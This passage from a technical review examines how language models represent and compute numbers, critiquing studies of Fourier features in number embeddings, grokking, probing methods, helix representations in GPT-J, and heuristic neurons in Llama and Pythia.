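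The two measures in the correlation may come from different tasks. The probes predict results modulo 59, but Zhang seems to have scored the models on ordinary arithmetic. Zhang compares Qwen's accuracy on pairs with and without a carry, and notes that its multiplication errors all occur for products of 696 or more, whereas results modulo 59 never exceed 58. If the scoring did use ordinary arithmetic, the correct answer for 40 + 30 would be 70 for the model and 11 for the probe. The two answers match only for the 51% of pairs whose sum is below 59. Only the code could settle what Zhang scored, but there is no obvious reason why a model that learned addition from ordinary text would reduce 70 to 11.

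### Where the answer first appears

Zhang also tried to find the position at which a model's answer becomes fixed. Zhang used the logit lens, which applies a model's final matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate stage to show which token ranks highest there. For Qwen, the logit lens gave the right answer at the equals sign in only 11% of cases, although the model went on to write the right answer in 41%. Zhang then supplied the correct answer one token at a time and recorded how often each model predicted the next token correctly.

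| Token after the equals sign | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-135M |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 50% | 10% |
| Third | 85.6% | 52.6% |
| Fourth | 100% | 83.3% |

For Qwen and SmolLM2, the first token is presumably a space, which would explain why neither model ever gets it wrong. The second token is the first digit of the answer, and Zhang concludes that the two models determine their answer at this position. In the Pythia models a whole number is a single token, so the answer comes immediately after the equals sign, where their accuracy is zero.

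Zhang defines the point of commitment as the first non-trivial position where accuracy drops below 95%. This identifies where a model starts to make mistakes, which may not be where it does the calculation. Qwen could have computed the sum by the time it reached the equals sign and stored it in a form that the logit lens cannot detect, because the next token is a space. Patching activations at each position would be a better test of where the calculation happens.

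The first digit is also the hardest one in ordinary addition. In 27 + 35, the final 2 depends only on 7 and 5, but the leading 6 depends on the tens digits and the carry from the units. Qwen did slightly better on pairs with a carry (47.3%) than on those without (42.3%), although one would expect carries to cause errors. Zhang takes this as a sign that Qwen computes the sum as a whole rather than digit by digit. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups also differ in other ways, such as the size of the numbers.

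Zhang reports another very high correlation, 0.993, between accuracy at the point of commitment and accuracy on whole answers. Calculating it from the four models with reported accuracies gives the same figure. A high correlation is almost inevitable here, because an answer with a wrong first digit is wrong and most errors occur at that digit. Multiplying Qwen's four accuracies in the table gives 42.8%, and multiplying SmolLM2's gives 4.4%, each close to that model's measured accuracy on whole answers.

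For probing, the token position matters more than this correlation. Sun and colleagues read Gemma's residual stream at the equals sign because Gemma produces its first digit from there. In Qwen, the equals sign is one token too early, and a probe there could miss a result that the model completes at the next position. If a probe reads too late, the first digit is already part of the input, and the probe can detect it even if the model hasn't calculated anything. Comparing all five models at the equals sign would measure Pythia at the position where it produces its first digit, but Qwen one position earlier. Zhang doesn't state which position or layer the concentration scores come from.

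### Forcing the structure into Pythia

The measurements so far are observational. Zhang also ran an experiment that changes the structure, by fine-tuning Pythia-70M with an extra term in its training loss:

L = L_CE + λ · L_Fourier

L_CE is the usual loss for predicting the right answer. L_Fourier penalises any power in the number embeddings outside the five strongest Fourier terms, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. With λ = 10, the toy network in *Grokking and the Fourier Manifold* grokked after 1,416 passes through the data instead of about 55,000, which is 39 times faster. With λ = 1, it took 2,156 passes.

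Zhang trained Pythia-70M for 60 passes with λ = 1. The concentration rose from 0.38 to 0.957, almost the toy network's level. (The main table gives a starting value of 0.355 for addition and 0.378 for multiplication, so the 0.38 may come from the wrong column.) Accuracy peaked at 20.3% and then collapsed. Zhang thinks the embeddings reached the right arrangement, but the rest of the network was not set up to use it.

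That is plausible, but the experiment leaves other explanations open. The penalty rewards the same quantity that Zhang measures, so a score of 0.957 mainly shows that the training achieved its target. Any five terms satisfy the penalty, including the slow waves of a number line. Zhang also doesn't report a run with λ = 0, so we can't tell whether the penalty helped or hindered. The improvement from almost nothing to 20.3% is large, but ordinary fine-tuning on sums might have achieved as much or more.

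The penalty may also conflict with the task. On circles modulo 59, the sums 11 and 70 are at the same angle. If Zhang scored the fine-tuned model on ordinary addition, the model could not distinguish these sums using the circles alone, and would need to represent the size of the numbers in some other way. The penalty shrinks any part of that representation that lies outside the five chosen terms.

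### Why good embeddings may not be enough

Good embeddings can be enough for a new network to generalise without delay. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained feed-forward networks on a quarter of the pairs in addition modulo 113, using several kinds of number embedding. With embeddings made of sines and cosines, the network generalised perfectly at the same time as it fitted the training data. The usual delay appeared when each number was a separate symbol, and also with embeddings from text-embedding-3-small, a general-purpose OpenAI model trained to convert text into vectors.

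The networks of Xu and colleagues started with random weights and could learn to use the embeddings they were given. Zhang changed Pythia's embeddings after its attention heads and MLPs had already learned to use the original ones. This could explain why the same kind of structure helped Xu's networks so much more than Pythia, although the tasks, architectures and amounts of training also differ.

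Toy networks can have good structure and poor answers too. Zhang trained a one-layer network on both addition and multiplication modulo 59, with a penalty that favoured circles in both orders of the numbers. The embeddings reached a concentration of about 77% in each order, but accuracy was only 26% on addition and 16% on multiplication. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which MLPs were trained on modular addition with so many wrong labels that their accuracy was 0.40%. The waves in their weights still had nearly the right phases (starting points in their cycles), and an idealised network built from those phases reached 95.8% accuracy.

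The presence of the right waves also doesn't show how a network combines them. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with an extra loss that pulled the hidden representations of certain pairs (a, b) together. Some runs grouped pairs with the same a + b, as the task requires. Others grouped pairs with the same a − b, which requires the same waves in a and b but a different combination of them. A third set of runs used random groups.

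| Pairs pulled together | Runs that generalised within 50,000 passes |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 10 of 10 |
| Same a + b | 22 of 30 |
| Same a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |

Grouping by a − b didn't prevent generalisation, but the typical run took about 25% longer than ordinary training from the same starting point. Grouping by a + b produced the fastest run, 2.75 times as fast as its ordinary counterpart. It shortened the typical run by 20% at the highest strength but lengthened it at lower strengths. Grouping by a + b also left 8 of 30 networks stuck. Howe attributes these failures to a side effect of the extra loss, which makes the weights two to three times larger overall. Training a network towards a particular structure can therefore disrupt its training even when the structure is correct, and something similar may have happened to Pythia.

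Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, offer a way to locate such a failure. They split a network into an encoder φ, which turns the input x into a final vector, and a readout W, the last matrix, which turns that vector into scores. The output is Wφ(x). They followed both parts while networks grokked modular addition, permutation composition, and a parity task. The encoder improved gradually from early in training. Depending on the task and architecture, roughly 5% to 50% of its total improvement on test examples came before test accuracy began to rise. Over the same period, the updates to the readout favoured the training examples.

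To separate the representation from the readout, Chou and colleagues train a new linear probe on the encoder's output and compare its accuracy with the network's own. If the probe is much more accurate, the representation is good and the errors come from the readout.

The parallel with Pythia is only partial. Zhang's penalty acts on the embeddings, at the start of the network, while the readout in this analysis is the last step. All of Pythia's attention heads and MLPs lie in between and count as part of the encoder. The same test would still work on the fine-tuned model. If a probe on the output of its last layer recovered far more than 20.3% of the sums, the final matrix would be the obstacle. If the probe did no better than the model, the layers in between probably failed to turn the circles into a sum. Zhang reports no such probe for the fine-tuned Pythia.

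## Why number embeddings are periodic in almost every language model

Zhang's measurements could not distinguish circles from simpler patterns, such as a number line or a dependence on the last digit. To find out where these patterns come from, Fu and colleagues trained many networks, changing the training text, architecture, training method and tokeniser one at a time. They found periodic structure in every system they examined, but part of it reflects how often people write round numbers.

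### Spikes in models and in plain text

Fu and colleagues computed Fourier spectra for the number embeddings of nine language models. Five are transformers, ranging from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and four (Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear) have other designs. They did the same for GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector based on the words around it. All eleven spectra had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The spectrum of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text had spikes at the same periods.

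The list of number frequencies is periodic because people prefer round numbers. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) counted 1.7 million numbers in the 100-million-word British National Corpus. The number 100 occurs 14,819 times, while 99 occurs 881 times and 101 occurs 429 times. In a statistical model that controlled for a number's size and for the special status of numbers such as 50 and 200, being a multiple of ten raised the expected frequency about twelvefold. Being a multiple of five added only about 6%, and the true effect may be zero.

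A preference for multiples of ten is enough to produce the spikes at periods 10, 5 and 2, because a pattern that depends only on the last digit can show up at all three. People don't also have to favour even numbers or numbers like 15 and 35.

A language model has to give common numbers higher scores than rare ones. The networks that Fu and colleagues trained use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score the next token, so the embeddings probably reflect directly how common each number is.

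Models share more than these three periods. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) ranked the frequencies in the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies, out of about 500, were the same in all eight. Embeddings of randomly chosen words didn't match this well. Štefánik and colleagues chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, so it somewhat overstates how well the models match. The pattern also continues beyond the embeddings. A probe made of sine waves could read numbers from most layers of six models, usually with over 90% accuracy, and did worst at the first and last layers.

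At least one model, OLMo 2 32B, is an exception. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) trained a probe that matches an embedding against a combination of sines and cosines for each candidate number. Since the waves continue along the whole number line, the probe can identify numbers that were missing from its training set. When tested on such numbers, it was almost perfect on most models but did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings barely resemble waves. OLMo 2 32B still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model can add well without this pattern in its embeddings. Štefánik and colleagues excluded models with more than 30 billion weights, so the perfect agreement they found doesn't cover this case.

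### Why a spike is not enough

If frequency alone can produce a spike, a spike is weak evidence that a model represents last digits. Fu and colleagues make this precise by proving that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read n modulo T, which is the last digit when T = 10.

Suppose we sort the embeddings of 0 to 999 into ten groups by last digit and average each group. The variance among these ten averages equals Φ/N, where N is the number of embeddings and Φ is the total power at the frequencies 1/10, 2/10, …, 9/10. If Φ is zero, the ten averages are equal, and a linear probe cannot use them to distinguish the last digits. In this sense, some power at these frequencies is necessary for a linear probe to read the last digit.

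(The first half of the theorem needs a small qualification. If one group has the values 0 and 0 and another has −1 and 1, their averages coincide, but a cut at 0.5 still classifies three of the four values correctly. A logistic probe fitted to these values would give both groups equal probability, however, so the result does hold for the kind of probe that Fu and colleagues use.)

Power at these frequencies is not sufficient, because it depends only on the averages and not on how widely each group spreads around its average. Fu and colleagues prove this with embeddings that consist of a single number:

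e(n) = A·r + B·m

Here r is the last digit and m is the rest of the number, so 47 has r = 7 and m = 4. A sets the distance between the groups, and B sets the spread within each group. The table uses A = 5 with two values of B from the paper's illustration.

| n | r | m | e(n) with B = 0.03 | e(n) with B = 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 17 | 7 | 1 | 35.03 | 66 |
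| 18 | 8 | 1 | 40.03 | 71 |
| 27 | 7 | 2 | 35.06 | 97 |
| 997 | 7 | 99 | 37.97 | 3,104 |

With B = 0.03, all numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 37.97, and those ending in 8 lie between 40 and 42.97. Nine cuts along the line separate the ten digits perfectly. With B = 31, each group spans almost the whole line and the groups interleave. A linear classifier can still divide the line into only ten intervals, one for each digit, so it classifies at most about 11% of the numbers correctly.

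Φ is the same in both cases because B moves the averages of all ten groups by the same amount. With B = 31, the power at period 10 is still about 2.6 times that of the neighbouring frequencies, so a researcher looking only at the spectrum would see a spike. With B = 50, the formula reduces to 5n, which is a plain number line. Φ is unchanged, but the spike disappears because the neighbouring frequencies are just as strong. The theorem is therefore about total power, whether or not it stands out as a spike.

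Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the spread within groups can lie in a different direction from the differences between them, in which case it doesn't make the groups harder to separate. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) found this arrangement in Qwen2.5-Math for the numbers 1 to 9, where the direction separating odd from even was 88.8 degrees from the direction for size. This is only mild evidence of organisation, since two random directions in so many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

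### The same text in different networks

To test whether the gap between spikes and readable digits occurs in practice, Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same ten billion tokens of educational web text. Most had slightly over 300 million weights, and all used the Llama 3 tokeniser, so each number from 0 to 999 was a single token. The networks included a transformer, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory), and two modern relatives of the LSTM, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2.

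They also compared two optimisers, Muon and AdamW, which are rules for adjusting the weights during training. The table gives Cohen's kappa for a linear probe that predicts the last digit from the embeddings.

| Network | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | not reported | about 0% |

All these networks have the familiar spikes. The LSTM fails despite its larger spike at period 10 because the spread within its groups is largest along the directions that matter most for telling the digits apart. Along the best such direction, the ratio of variance between groups to variance within them is about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the frequency list, which suggests that its embeddings contain little information about numbers beyond how common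 they are.

Neither the optimiser nor the network's depth explains this failure. The transformer reached 72.1% with the LSTM's optimiser, and an LSTM with four layers did no better than one with twelve. Adding residual connections, which give the LSTM a running sum like a transformer's residual stream, raised its scores to 85% for parity and 39% for the last digit. Word2vec and PPMI, two classical methods based on which words occur near each other, reached 29.3% and 27.1% for the last digit on the same text.

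A linear probe can score poorly on a remainder even when the embeddings contain the information needed to determine it. For the transformer trained with Muon, probes scored 96.1% for parity and 85.4% for the last digit, but only 63.5% for the remainder modulo 5. The last digit determines that remainder, so the information must be present. But a probe for modulo 5 has to put numbers ending in 3 and 8 in the same class, and those two groups may lie far apart with other groups between them, which would make the class hard to separate linearly.

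The small transformer scored near zero on remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9, which the last digit doesn't determine. Fu and colleagues ran the same probes on eight larger pre-trained models, and some did much better. The table shows kappa scores for four of the eight. Negative values are below chance.

| Model | Mod 2 | Mod 3 | Mod 5 | Mod 7 | Mod 9 | Mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 99.4 | −3.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 | 99.9 |
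| Mamba-2.8B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 5.7 | 30.6 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

Decimal notation suggests why a model would learn last digits, but not why it would learn remainders modulo 7. Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern either, since Falcon-Mamba-7B scored 48.5 for modulo 3, about half the score of the smaller Mamba-2.8B.

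### Which parts of the text matter

Fu and colleagues next kept the transformer and the optimiser (Muon) fixed and removed different kinds of information from the training data. In some runs they replaced the numbers in the text, and in others they left the text unchanged but limited which tokens the network could use together.

| Change to the training data | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
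| None | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2% |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Number sequences swapped between texts | 28.8% |
| Every number redrawn at random by frequency | about 0% |

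The Fourier spectra were nearly identical in all ten cases. The last row is the clearest test of the frequency explanation, because in that run each number occurred as often as before but had no relation to the words or numbers around it. The spectrum still had spikes, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance.

Swapping replaces the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other documents, which removes the link between numbers and words but keeps the order of the numbers. The remaining 28.8% must therefore come from how numbers follow one another. A network given one number at a time can learn only from the surrounding words, and it still reaches 45.0%. Neither source alone is enough for the full 85.4%. The two effects are hard to compare exactly, because limiting how many numbers the network receives together also shortens its text.

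Even a single neighbouring token helps. The probe reaches 40.6% with windows of two tokens, where the network can use only one token to predict the next. English has some obvious clues in neighbouring tokens, such as the endings in 21st, 22nd and 23rd, but the experiment doesn't show which words matter most.

In the unmodified run, Fourier power and probe accuracy at periods 2, 5 and 10 both rose smoothly from the start of training, without the late jump of a grokking network. This is unsurprising, because the modulo-113 network trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times and could memorise them, whereas this transformer made only one pass through its ten billion tokens.

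Fu and colleagues also checked whether readable digits are associated with faster learning. They fine-tuned two of the pre-trained transformers on adding six-digit and nine-digit numbers. The one pre-trained on the original text learned much faster than the one pre-trained on randomly redrawn numbers. But the comparison doesn't isolate the role of the last digit, because redrawing the numbers also destroyed any information about their size and order.

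### Symmetry in language statistics

These experiments show that the company numbers keep in text matters, but not why it should produce waves. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive a reason for simple word embeddings. Methods such as word2vec learn from a table of word pairs. The entry for words i and j is approximately

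M(i, j) = log( P(i, j) / (P(i)·P(j)) ),

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words near each other and P(i) and P(j) are their individual frequencies. The entry is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict. Training finds the strongest independent patterns in this table (its leading eigenvectors) and uses them as the coordinates of the embeddings.

Suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the time between them, so that January and March have the same value as June and August. Moving every month forward by one then leaves the table unchanged. The independent patterns in such a table are waves, because a shifted wave is still a wave with the same period. The slowest pair of waves, a sine and a cosine with a period of one year, places the months on a circle. (Months and weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B have a section of their own below.)

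The amplitude of each wave depends on how co-occurrence changes with distance. In Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially for months and years. The predicted amplitude of a wave with frequency k is then √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)), where a larger σ means a slower decline. Lower-frequency waves therefore have larger amplitudes. Years and ordinary numbers don't wrap around as months do, so the theory predicts that they form an open curve with smaller ripples instead of a circle.

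Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B. The curve for years in the Wikipedia embeddings has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss the wars that those years don't fit the pattern of the years around them.

The words in a sequence don't even have to occur together. When Karkada and colleagues erased the co-occurrence information for every pair of months, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in the right order around a circle. Other words indicate the season, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August". In a smaller test, a few seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Something similar may explain why Fu and colleagues' transformer learned a lot about last digits from text in which it never saw two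 numbers together.

This theory explains a number line better than it explains the spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. If co-occurrence simply declines with distance, no short period stands out. A spike at period 10 would require numbers ten apart to occur together more often, relative to chance, than numbers nine or eleven apart. The theorem's general form allows this, but the tests cover months, years and US states, not ordinary numbers. Round numbers also violate the symmetry assumption, since writers use 100 differently from 99. In Gemma, years with the same last digit have similar representations, but Karkada and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's tokeniser, which splits years into digits.

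The slow waves could still explain part of the Fourier concentration that Zhang measured, because ordinary co-occurrence may be enough to produce a number line.

### Learning from addition alone

Periodic embeddings can arise without training on text. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch only on addition problems, and the outcome depended on how the tokeniser split the numbers.

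When the numbers had up to nine digits, and therefore up to three tokens, both optimisers produced sharp spikes and almost perfect probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. A circular probe identified the last digit with 84% accuracy.

When all numbers and sums were below 1,000, and so were single tokens, the results varied from run to run. Networks trained with Muon had spikes unrelated to decimal digits, and linear probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, one network grokked after roughly 1.6 to 2 billion tokens and another never generalised. The circular probe's accuracy was 11%, compared with 10% for guessing.

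Carrying explains the difference. Take 123,700 + 456,600 = 580,300, which the tokeniser splits after every third digit. The last tokens add up to 700 + 600 = 1,300, but the network has to write 300 and carry 1. The first tokens then give 123 + 456 + 1 = 580. In general, each token of the answer is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000,

where a and b are the corresponding tokens of the two numbers and the carry is 0 or 1. The network therefore has to learn addition modulo 1000 even though the task as a whole is ordinary addition. Since 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1000, circles with these periods fit the task. The shared matrix for embeddings and output scores puts direct pressure on the embeddings to take this form.

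When all sums are below 1,000, none of them wrap around. The examples would be the same if the task were addition modulo 1111, so they don't favour decimal periods over others.

The two tasks also differ in the size of the numbers and in how often each example appears in training, so Fu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by training on six-digit addition with two tokenisers. The structure appeared when the tokeniser split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens.

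They then changed the base in which the numbers were written. After training in base 10, probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 perfectly. After training in base 15, they did the same for 3, 5 and 15, so the periods come from the notation. In base 16, the probes performed at chance and the spectrum had no peaks related to the base.

Fu and colleagues explain the base-16 result with the Chinese remainder theorem. Addition modulo 10 splits into separate additions modulo 2 and modulo 5, and addition modulo 15 splits into additions modulo 3 and modulo 5. Addition modulo 16 has no such split, because 16 is a power of 2, so they argue that training puts too little pressure on the network to learn the smaller cycles. This can't be the whole explanation, because addition modulo 113 doesn't split either (113 is prime), yet toy networks reliably learn circles for it. Parity is also as easy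 to read from the last digit in base 16 as in base 10, so the failure of the modulo-2 probe is especially puzzling.

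## How pre-trained models add ordinary numbers

Ordinary sums don't wrap around, so a model needs some measure of their size as well as their last digit. A model that only rotated numbers on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 would get the last digit of 36 + 59 but could not tell 95 from 85 or 195. Since 2024, several groups have studied how pre-trained models get both right. They describe the mechanism as a sum of waves, a rotating helix, a collection of simple rules, a separate calculation for each digit, or parallel paths of different precision. Working 36 + 59 through each description shows how much they overlap.

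### Rough size and last digit in GPT-2-XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The questions were in English, such as "Put together 15 and 93." The fine-tuned model got 99.74% of unseen sums right.

Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer and found that the model approaches the answer gradually. Between layers 20 and 30, its top-ranked answer is mostly wrong, but often within 10 of the right one. Some components raise the scores of all numbers near the answer, which they call approximation. Others raise the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as the answer when divided by some number, which they call classification. For example, the MLP in layer 33 favours even numbers for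 15 + 93 = 108.

In Fourier terms, the model uses long waves to approximate the answer and short waves to classify it by remainder. A wave with a period of several hundred gives 94 and 95 nearly the same score, and a wave with period 10 gives 85, 95 and 105 the same score. For 36 + 59, the long waves would place the answer somewhere in the nineties, a wave with period 2 would raise the scores of odd numbers, and a wave with period 5 would raise the scores of multiples of 5. Together they would select 95, the only odd multiple of 5 between 86 and 104.

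Zhou and colleagues tested this by removing either the long waves or the short ones (periods of about 10 or less) from each attention and MLP output, while changing the output as little as possible. The table gives the accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed from | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLPs | 5.94% | 27.08% |
| MLPs only | 35.89% | 98.10% |
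| Attention only | 99.12% | 78.36% |

The errors also fit the account. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention outputs, its errors were smaller than 6.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines its last digit. The table supports the claim about MLPs better than the claim about attention. Accuracy falls by 21 percentage points when short waves are removed from attention alone, by less than 2 when they are removed from the MLPs alone, and by 73 when they are removed from both. The MLPs must therefore be able to supply much of the last-digit information when attention does not.

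### What pre-training contributes

Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random starting weights. It reached 94.44%, often missed by one, and showed no spikes in its embeddings or its output scores. (Fu and colleagues' later experiments suggest why: when every sum fits in a single token, nothing in the task favours decimal periods.)

The contrast was larger in GPT-2-small, which has 124 million weights. Trained from scratch, it got 53.95% of the sums right. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the number embeddings of a pre-trained model, froze them, and started all the other weights at random, it reached 100% in each of five runs and learned much faster. Xu, Ni and colleagues got a similar result with sine and cosine embeddings in modular addition. But pre-trained embeddings also encode the order of the numbers, so Zhou and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that the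 periodic part alone caused the improvement.

The evidence from models without fine-tuning is more indirect. With four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J (6 billion weights) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) had spikes at the same short periods in their output scores. Multiples of 10 made up 93% of GPT-J's errors, 73% of Phi-2's, and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. When an error is a multiple of 10, the last digit is right. Short waves would produce this pattern, but so would any other method that handles the last digit separately.

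### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined the internals of three pre-trained models without fine-tuning them. Of the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the activation at the token for a number a is a weighted combination of

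a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A helix, the shape of a coiled spring, combines a circle with a line, so the numbers go round as they move steadily along it. Here four circles share one line. To add 36 and 59, a model would rotate each circle as in the Clock algorithm. The table gives the positions on each circle as fractions of a turn.

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | Possible answers there |
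|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | odd numbers |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | 95 and 195 |

The line then separates 95 from 195.

To check whether GPT-J uses this shape, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number, a′ + b, replaced the activation at a′ with the fitted helix for a, and measured how much the score of the answer a + b rose. The next table gives the result at each method's best layer.

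| What they inserted | Rise in the answer's score |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

Principal components are a demanding baseline because they are the directions along which the activations vary most. Nine of them recover 73% of the full effect. The helix recovers 86%, also with nine functions, one of which (the sine with period 2) is zero for every whole number. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula can't fit just any data. Removing the helix from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

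The helix covers other tasks less well. For subtracting 23 it did almost as well as the real activation (7.05 against 7.45), but for multiplying by 1.5 it reached only 5.16 against 7.86, and the principal components did better at 6.65. GPT-J's representation of numbers must therefore contain something more that these tasks use. (Later re-tests of the helix shape belong with the discussion of probes, further on.)

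Circles may be useful because adding numbers along a line requires extreme precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit, and then added numbers by adding their positions along it. For sums up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80%. On a circle with period 10, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, so small errors matter less.

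### From two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers:

1. The tokens for a and b hold a helix for each number.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few more heads, turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

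Several patching experiments support this outline. At some layers, a helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did. Twenty of the 448 attention heads together produced about 84% of the effect of all 448. Eleven of the twenty mainly copy a and b, five pass on the sum, and four do both. Eleven of the 28 MLPs were enough to produce 95% of the effect of all 28.

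The account is less exact for individual neurons. GPT-J still got 80% of the prompts right with about 1% of the neurons active and the rest held at their averages. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each of the 4,587 active neurons as a sum of waves and straight lines in a, b and a + b. When they replaced the real inputs with these formulas, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the same neurons and their real inputs.

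They could not explain step 3, the central step of the Clock. They show that helices for a and b go into these MLP layers and a helix for a + b comes out. They suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles, but could not isolate that calculation. The Pizza algorithm also starts from circles for a and b and ends with the direction of their sum, so this evidence doesn't rule it out.

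The helix for a + b also explained less in Llama than in GPT-J or Pythia, although Llama is by far the best of the three at addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may also use other methods, perhaps because its MLPs are gated. Each neuron in a gated MLP multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, while a neuron in GPT-J uses only one.

When GPT-J answers with a wrong number, it is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Forgotten carries don't seem to explain the answers that are 10 too low, since these were no more common when the units digits required a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the errors arise in the last step. The final scores tend to peak at every tenth number and to be higher for smaller numbers, so for 36 + 59 the most likely wrong answer would be 85.

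### Heuristic neurons

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives a different account of two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. It starts from neurons instead of number representations, and also analyses Llama 3 8B and 70B, covering all four basic operations. It argues that language models combine many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than following a general algorithm or memorising answers.

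The first step was to find the components that matter, using patching. When everything else was replaced by its average activation, these components kept 96% of the right answer's relative score. In Llama 3 8B, the answer can be read at the last token from layer 16 onward, and about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers are enough to produce it.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the problem. Many of the plots showed patterns that are easy to describe. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the score of 158. Other neurons respond to different properties of the problem, and the right answer gets the highest score because many of them raise it. For 36 + 59, these properties might include an even first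 number, a sum between 90 and 100, and a sum that is a multiple of 5.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. To test the rules causally, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems covered by that rule, and by less on other problems. Several rules may support each answer, which would explain why accuracy didn't fall further.

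The rules have exceptions. For example, a neuron for even first numbers may stay inactive for some of them. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons contributed slightly less to the correct answer's score.

In saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in training, the heuristic neurons accumulated gradually, with no sudden replacement of one mechanism by another. This differs from grokking, but the analysis began with the copy from step 23,000 of 143,000, the first with good arithmetic, so it would have missed an abrupt change before then.

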